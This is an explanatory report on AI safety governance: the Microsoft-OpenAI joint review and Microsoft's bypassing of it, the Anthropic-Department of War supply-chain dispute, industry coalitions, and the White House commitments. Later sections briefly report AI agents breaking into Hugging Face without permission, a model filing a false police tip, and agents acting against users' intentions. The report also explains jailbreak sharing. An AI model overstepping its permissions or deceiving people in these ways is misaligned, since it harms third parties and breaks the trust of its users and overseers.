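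Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further and claimed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's answers don't prove this. Even if Altman was wrong about whether the model needed a review, OpenAI could still have carried one out. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified on the assumption that Molo was right. He said directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, much the same argument as Campbell's about precedent.

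Altman rejected the attack on his character, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). In 2024, OpenAI had told Kokotajlo's group that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Neither statement addresses the particular approvals.

The trial was also a poor setting for learning more about them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Musk also owned a competing developer, xAI. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

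### The link to Altman's dismissal

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They named no incident as the reason, and the Indian test and the three enhancements were examples of a wider complaint. The directors had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, and McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

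The approvals were still a particularly serious example. OpenAI's directors did not test models themselves, so they depended on executives to report the safety board's decisions. If an executive told them that the safety board had approved three features when it had approved only one, the directors would have seen no reason to intervene over the other two, however well the reviewers had done their work.

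OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive, but they could not dismiss anyone at Microsoft, which had skipped the review. Altman's dismissal lasted only days. More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Murati supported Altman's return despite her complaints about him, because she believed OpenAI was at risk of falling apart.

Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman then lost their seats. When Toner and McCauley publicly criticised him in May 2024, two of the new directors defended him as "highly forthcoming" (Business Insider, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*, 2024). An independent investigation into the allegations against him did not produce a written report, according to Tech Brew, so the public has no document showing what, if anything, it found about the safety approvals.

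### Why Microsoft could bypass the review

Microsoft and OpenAI were reviewing models that they both wanted to sell. Early in 2023 Microsoft was in a hurry, because some of its employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Microsoft launched it anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI could not easily insist, since it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. It also developed its models on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft could probably start testing a model without waiting for OpenAI to send it.

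Outsiders couldn't put pressure on the companies either, because nobody was required to tell them what had happened. The allegation came out in Kokotajlo's interview, about a year and a half after the Indian complaints. It came out then because Kokotajlo, a former employee, was willing to risk shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. A safety procedure shouldn't depend on someone taking that kind of risk.

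The companies also stated no penalty for skipping the review. If the agreement had suspended Microsoft's access to new OpenAI models for six months after any unapproved deployment, Microsoft's managers would have had to weigh a few weeks of early testing against losing technology their products were coming to rely on. As it was, Microsoft tested early and still launched the new Bing in February 2023.

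The published descriptions of the safety board give nobody a definite right to block Microsoft, although the companies reportedly included a firm veto in their 2019 investment deal that let Microsoft block one of OpenAI's safety promises. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that comes close to building AGI safely first. Amodei had made this commitment his main safety demand when Microsoft invested. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had received the power to veto a merger between OpenAI and such a rival.

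The review may still have been useful. Preparing the documents probably led teams to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, and a review can improve a model without delaying it. If the story about the three enhancements is accurate, the board had at least not approved everything OpenAI proposed. Failures are also more likely than successes to reach the press. To Kokotajlo, OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down, but he saw only part of the company's work. The companies could largely settle whether the review worked by publishing a list of the models the board reviewed, with the dates and the changes it required.

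### Does the board still operate?

The companies haven't made this clear. In its July 2024 letter, OpenAI described the board as a working body, but the terms the companies published in October 2025 did not mention it. The companies may have kept the board, merged it into another process or let it lapse.

In July 2024, OpenAI was still telling senators that the Deployment Safety Board would approve deployments. Two months earlier, Morris (2024), *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, had reported on the company's new Safety and Security Committee. The full headline says that OpenAI had dismantled "the old one", which therefore cannot mean the Deployment Safety Board.

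OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the company's leaders before release. The Sun Journal described the group's role in the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, when the testing schedule was tight. An OpenAI representative said executives had agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. Microsoft has had its own safety framework since 2025.

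None of these arrangements is a joint review, so they don't clearly replace what the board was meant to do. OpenAI's advisers can advise OpenAI's leaders to make changes, but Microsoft decided to run the Indian test. The same problem could now arise with other companies, because OpenAI has been free since April 2026 to sell its products through any cloud provider. A board with members from only Microsoft and OpenAI would have no obvious authority over a test that Amazon decided to run.

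## What safety terms do other AI partnerships contain?

Very few safety terms in other AI partnerships are public. The published terms of other large deals between cloud companies and AI developers mostly cover money, computing and access to technology. The clearest safety limits appear in developers' usage policies, which forbid customers from using a model for certain purposes. In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tried to make Anthropic drop two such limits and punished it for refusing. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

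### What the investors obtained

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can order companies to hand over confidential documents. It used that power to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) puts Amazon's publicly reported investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion, both well below Microsoft's in OpenAI.

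FTC staff sorted the main terms under five headings, and none of them is safety. The investors' rights varied between the deals, and the staff often withheld which company had which:

- **Ownership:** The investors received equity and a share of revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.
- **Consultation:** At least one deal let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
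- **Exclusivity:** At least one developer effectively could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- **Spending:** Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's.
- **Information:** Cloud companies gained access to details of how developers built and tested their models, and to sensitive financial data. At least one deal let the partners place employees in each other's teams.

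Some of these rights could help with safety. Advance notice might give Amazon or Google time to object to a risky release, and an engineer working inside a developer might notice that it had skipped a test. But a right to be consulted doesn't include a veto. The cloud companies also had commercial uses for what they learned, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

The exclusivity term could even make a cautious release harder. A developer that wanted to try a new model on a few of its own customers first might have had to offer it through its partner's cloud at the same time.

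The FTC report quotes one remark about safety. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a company spokesperson promised regular meetings with stakeholders to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". This statement to the press doesn't show that the contract required these meetings.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships and had decided by March 2025 that none qualified for investigation as a merger. Its decisions depended on whether merger law applied, so it had little reason to examine safety terms.

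Later deals look similar, judging by what is public. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amazon announced a computing partnership with OpenAI the same month and an investment in the company in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI can each now turn to another cloud provider if one insists on a strict safety term.

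### How a usage policy reaches the customer

A usage policy often has to reach a model's users through another company. DoorDash, for example, runs a voice assistant on models it accesses through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting out AI models. Anthropic's rules bind a company like DoorDash only if Amazon makes accepting them a condition of access. A customer that breaks the rules can then lose access if someone notices the violation.

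The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also trains the model itself to behave in line with human values and intentions.

Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, gives Anthropic much less control. A monitoring system scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and the system can't block anything. Once the department or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The court therefore called the usage policy for the department "a purely contractual limit". If officials had used Claude for something the policy forbade, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak. It could then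 have gone to court or refused to supply the next model.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The department's policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control.

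These terms are much more specific than the "appropriate safety guardrails" in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, because they name the forbidden uses. People could still disagree about where ordinary intelligence work becomes mass surveillance.

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. The two sides exchanged draft wording for months. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI services contracts.

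Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two measures seem inconsistent, since they treat Anthropic as both a danger to the military's systems and essential to them.

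Amodei said publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so his ban, as worded, would have ended the partnerships that supply Anthropic with computing. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley.

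On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department, but Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the business, so the memo is weak evidence about what OpenAI signed. Hegseth's January order is a better guide. If OpenAI's contract follows it, the contract can't forbid any lawful use, and a technical safeguard can restrict the department only as far as the department accepts it. The docket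 published with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

### The arguments on each side

Anthropic gave a different reason for each prohibition. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes would have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would still allow some of the surveillance that worried Anthropic most.

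The argument about weapons is the stronger of the two for a supplier to make, because Anthropic knows how its models fail. The argument about surveillance depends on what the law ought to forbid, and the department could fairly reply that Congress should decide that. Even so, a company doesn't ordinarily have to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

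Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, prohibiting these two uses would have restricted the department little in practice.

The department objected to letting a company decide where the limits lay. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone. However, the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

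Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical technology shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker justification for Trump's order, which also applied to agencies that have nothing to do with the military.

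The government also argued that it could not simply test Claude for hidden problems, because AI models are, in its lawyers' words, "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department couldn't evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). If so, the department has to trust whoever supplies its models. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other such model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

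### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for appeals. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
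| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Permanently blocked | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk under Section 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with the company. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude.

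In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued, describing the possible harm as "relatively contained" financial damage to one company. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the broader law covers what a supplier does to its product, regardless of the supplier's motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulating it.

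The majority pointed out that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one 2025 case described in the California record, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The majority worried that a defence system relying on Claude might similarly "fail to engage".

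The courts also disagreed about why the department had acted. Lin saw it as punishment for criticism. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the DC Circuit majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Michael's memo somewhat supports both views. In it, he complains of "terms of service that would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

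The majority in the Washington ruling treated Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into Claude as a reason to exclude the company. This gives the department's other suppliers a legal reason to leave such restrictions out, or at least to get the department's agreement to each one beforehand. That is a problem for safety, because trained restrictions work even when the developer can't see what the customer is doing, which makes them better protection than contract terms.

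Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Any contractor that insists on a safety term can lose a customer, but few customers can also make other companies stop using the contractor's product.

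For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it on department work. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

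Anthropic kept its two prohibitions after Hegseth told it the consequences of refusing. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect. The refusal is therefore a plausible costly signal, meaning one that a careless company would find too expensive to imitate.

### What secrecy hides

The public knows this much about Anthropic's terms largely because the negotiations failed. The lawsuits made public emails, internal memos and descriptions of the usage policy that neither side would normally have published. If Michael and Amodei had agreed on the draft they were discussing in early March, they might have kept, changed or dropped the two prohibitions without outsiders seeing the wording.

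No comparable dispute has made Amazon's or Google's contracts with Anthropic public. FTC staff read confidential documents, but they were studying competition, and they removed or anonymised much of what they found before publishing. Their report might therefore not mention a clause that let Amazon refuse to host a dangerous model, even if one existed. Staff could also easily have missed such a clause if the companies had put it in a technical annex or a separate cloud contract.

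The lack of a published safety term is poor evidence that a contract has none. It is slightly better evidence that it has no strong one, since a company with a firm right to block unsafe releases would have some reason to advertise it. But companies also keep useful terms secret to protect their bargaining position with other partners. The public record doesn't show whether Amazon or Google could stop Anthropic from releasing a model they considered unsafe, so outsiders shouldn't assume either could.

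## What do industry coalitions require of their members?

Industry coalitions require little of a company once it has joined. Microsoft belongs to four that deal with AI safety or deceptive media, and none has published a penalty for members that ignore their commitments. The coalition that maintains a labelling standard comes closest, because it can leave a faulty product off its public list.

The four coalitions do different work. The Frontier Model Forum deals with severe risks from the most capable models. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, brings companies together with universities and campaign groups to discuss AI's effects on society. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and others started the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to maintain a technical standard for labelling where an image, video or recording came from. The fourth is little more than a joint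 pledge. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | C2PA | Munich accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Companies that develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Companies, universities, nonprofits and media organisations | Organisations that sign its membership agreement | Technology companies whose tools or platforms could create or spread election fakes |
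| What a member must do | Show that it has safety processes; take part in the Forum's work | Support shared principles; take part in discussions | Accept the standard's patent terms; using the standard is optional | Pursue eight commitments where they fit its services |
| What it pays | Fees, for at least three years; amount unpublished | Companies contribute money, as do foundations | Depends on the class of membership | Nothing |
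| Who checks | The Forum, on entry; nobody named after that | Nobody named | A conformance programme checks products; anyone can check a labelled file | Nobody |
| What happens after a breach | No published consequence | No published consequence | A product can miss the list of conforming products | No stated consequence |

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

From the start, the Forum's four founders invited other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six.

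A member has to work with frontier models. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines these as general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leaders by several months and still qualify. The Forum says it chose this broad definition to let more companies contribute, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that no startups are members, and neither is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

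Technical ability isn't enough to get in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in September 2024, also required a company to:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- give evidence of safety reviews throughout a model's life that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment";
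- give evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the Forum's workshops and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

Anyone can check the first of these by looking for the document. The second requires less than it seems to, because a company could meet it with a review that has never delayed anything. Microsoft's joint review with OpenAI would presumably have counted as evidence, since it existed on paper and could have delayed a release, even though Microsoft had bypassed it in India.

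The page doesn't mention any later check on members or any procedure for expelling one. The Forum would also find it hard to discipline a member, because member companies fund it through fees and their representatives make up its operating board. If Microsoft skipped a safety review, for example, the people with authority to object would work for Microsoft, its competitors and a developer it partly owns.

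### The information-sharing agreement

The Forum's most concrete achievement is a March 2025 agreement, signed by all its members, that lets them warn each other about dangerous flaws and capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

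Suppose a researcher at Google discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and suspects that it works on other companies' models too. Based on the published descriptions, sharing it would go roughly like this:

1. Google checks that the information fits one of three categories. These are flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help develop biological weapons or to act autonomously. A jailbreak belongs in the first.
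2. Google decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary, so Google can keep the jailbreak to itself.
3. If it shares, the information goes confidentially to other members. The Forum has built legal and technical systems for this, which it says protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.
4. Microsoft, as a recipient, may use the jailbreak only for listed purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives nine, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. All nine concern safety or security, so Microsoft couldn't use the information in an advertisement against Google.

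The restrictions on use make the agreement more credible. Google's lawyers would be reluctant to release details of a weakness if a rival could use them commercially, and engineers are more likely to read a few relevant warnings than frequent general news about AI.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests whose answers could help a legitimate scientist or someone building a weapon. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but did not describe any.

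There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the Forum could publish how many warnings each company sent, or how long the others took to fix the problem, without helping an attacker. The full agreement is also secret. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that this makes it impossible to tell whether or how anyone would enforce it. A company that found a serious flaw affecting its rivals and stayed silent would not violate the published terms.

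The founders intended the Forum to help companies share information with governments and civil society as well. By May 2026 only members had taken part in the sharing, though the Forum planned to include other frontier companies and was exploring how to include governments.

One reported use of the Forum also protects its members' revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Stopping this could improve safety, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But one would expect companies that cared only about money to cooperate in this way too.

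Even here, cooperation has been limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" when merely discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security, they had not discussed how to counter it.

### Reports, and the incidents of 2026

By 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed five technical reports and 18 shorter issue briefs. They cover, for example, how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, where to set the thresholds in a safety framework and how to use outside assessors. Shared methods make results comparable. If Google and Anthropic each say that a model "performed poorly" on biological weapons, an outsider learns much more when both used the same test.

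However, the membership criteria don't require companies to follow this advice. A member can release a model without a third-party assessment, even after helping to write a report on such assessments.

The Forum had an obvious occasion to do more in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) when, without permission, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other incidents followed, and some took months to become public. On 18 July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

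The Forum published a brief on security practices for agents on 3 June, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. As of 10 September, its publications page had nothing about the incidents. The newest item, dated 31 July, was about AI agents and biological tools. The Forum doesn't appear to have made a public statement about the incidents elsewhere.

Members may well have warned each other privately, since the agreement covers model autonomy. The Forum also argued in its May brief that voluntary sharing suits near misses too minor to report formally to a government. But the public can't tell whether OpenAI warned the other five companies, or how quickly. Hugging Face, the company under attack, wasn't a member, so a warning sent only to members would not have reached it.

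Outsiders learned more from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In May 2026 it had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the Forum's six members, had given METR access to internal models and non-public information, which showed that they could let an outside body examine their failures and publish its findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR then asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

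### A second body for the same companies

Three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are now planning a separate standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Microsoft, the Forum's fourth founder, isn't among the reported planners.

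The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Li Jia adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. Many of those commitments are vague, so this would fill a large gap.

According to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026), the companies modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA works under a federal regulator. Most brokers must join it to do business with the public, and it can fine or expel them. The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without similar federal backing,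 the new authority would write rules as FINRA does but lack its power to make members follow them, because an AI company expelled from a voluntary body could carry on selling its models.

Li reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The companies could answer this criticism by publishing the new body's penalties before it starts work.

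### Why outsiders can check a technical standard

C2PA requires less of its members than the Forum does, but outsiders can verify much more of what it produces. If Microsoft announced that its image generator labels every picture under the C2PA standard, anyone could test this by making a picture and opening the file in a free checking tool.

The label records which program made the image and how anyone has edited it since. It includes a digital signature from whoever issued it and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the image's contents. The tool recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the label. If someone has secretly altered the image, the two won't match. If the generator never attached a label, the tool won't find one, and Microsoft's announcement will be false.

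A valid label shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it, but the signer could still have recorded something untrue. People can remove a label, for example by taking a screenshot, so a missing label on a picture found online proves little. Members also don't have to use the standard in all their products, so an unlabelled picture is evidence of a broken promise only if the company had separately promised to label it.

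Nobody could run a similar test on the Partnership on AI's founding principles, which are statements of intention. In one, members say they will seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible. Microsoft could release a product that put thousands of people out of work and still say, perhaps sincerely, that it was seeking this, because the principle sets no standard for who has to benefit or by how much.

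The Munich accord falls between the two. It defined its subject fairly precisely, as convincing AI-made audio, video or images that falsely depict candidates or officials, or mislead voters about how to vote. It didn't cover written text. But the commitments to detect and deal with such fakes on the companies' platforms each begin with "seeking", so they are intentions too. The companies' promise to tell the public about their policies is easier to check. The accord was written for the 2024 elections, and no outside body had the job of judging the results.

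### Who has left, and why

There appears to be no public case of any of the four expelling a member. The best-documented departure is the resignation from the Partnership on AI of Access Now, a group that campaigns for human rights online. Access Now had hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, but warned when it joined that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards.

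Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. Its letter to the partnership's leaders said it had valued the conversations with other members but found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society", and had not found that the partnership changed the attitude of member companies. Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied that its staff worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, VentureBeat reported.

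Both could be right, since private persuasion can work without a campaign group noticing. But the partnership made its influence hard to demonstrate. According to VentureBeat, it published its members' names but rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper. When it opposed using algorithms to decide who should stay in jail before trial, for instance, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether Microsoft had supported that position, resisted it or ignored the discussion.

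The partnership also lost its first Chinese corporate member, Baidu, which joined in 2018 and left in 2020, reportedly because of the cost. Resignation is the main sanction in a voluntary coalition, but it hurts the coalition rather than the member at fault. Access Now could reduce the partnership's credibility somewhat by leaving, but it could not make Microsoft or Facebook do anything.

### Is it better to have them?

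The best argument for coalitions is that a company often can't protect the public alone. If OpenAI learns that a certain kind of prompt extracts weapons advice from most models, fixing only its own models leaves the advice available elsewhere. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks in an industry where competition pushes companies to neglect safety. Private channels may also suit research that a company would show its rivals but not publish. Forum members scored higher than other companies on the 2023 White House commitments, although companies that already take safety seriously may be more likely to join.

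A coalition can also make cooperation legally safer. US antitrust authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations between competitors in late 2024, and getting their advice on a specific plan can take months. The Forum can't exempt its members from the law, but it can give them agreed topics for sharing information and limits on using that information, so that a company's lawyers don't have to review each warning to a rival from scratch.

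This protection is weakest for coordinated pauses in development. An article in Lawfare argues that such a pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble. If three companies agreed to delay their next models for two months so that a government laboratory could test them, a court might treat this as competitors agreeing to restrict supply, which can be illegal whatever their reasons.

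A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would give antitrust protection to companies that cooperate to address listed AI security risks, including through joint delays. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address those risks, and they would have to notify the Justice Department before any delay. An article in Just Security supports the bill, and its authors' organisation advised the bill's sponsors. The article calls antitrust fears a central obstacle to cooperation but concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also hold companies back.

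Critics object that coalitions let companies write rules for themselves, and sometimes for competitors who had no say. Forum members decide what counts as good practice and receive warnings that smaller developers don't. ProMarket similarly criticizes Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 large firms early access to an advanced Anthropic model, so they could secure their systems before outsiders could. Li reports that some people in the industry fear the new standards authority will shut out developers of open models in the same way. Research on self-regulation in the chemical industry supports another concern, that a coalition can improve its members' reputations without improving their conduct.

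The Forum's information sharing seems worth having, because even a few early warnings could prevent serious harm and the agreement has few downsides for the public. Membership in the Forum is much less useful as evidence that a company is careful. Antitrust law may explain why the six companies haven't agreed to slow down together, but it is a poor explanation for why the Forum doesn't publish which of them follow its advice.

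## What have companies promised the White House, and did they keep the promises?

Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, made eight safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2024, the average company had published evidence of keeping a little over half of what it had promised, and Microsoft had done so for nearly three-quarters. In September 2026, six companies made new promises about internal controls and audits. It is too early to judge these because the first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026.

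### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out what the first seven companies promised in July of that year. In short, each company said it would:

1. Red-team its models, using its own staff and independent experts, before every major release. The testers should pay attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias.
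2. Share information about dangers with other companies and governments, and join or set up a forum for common standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to staff who need it, storing the weights securely and running a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme.
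5. Mark AI-generated audio and images, and offer a tool for checking whether its own system made a given item.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering safety tests, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

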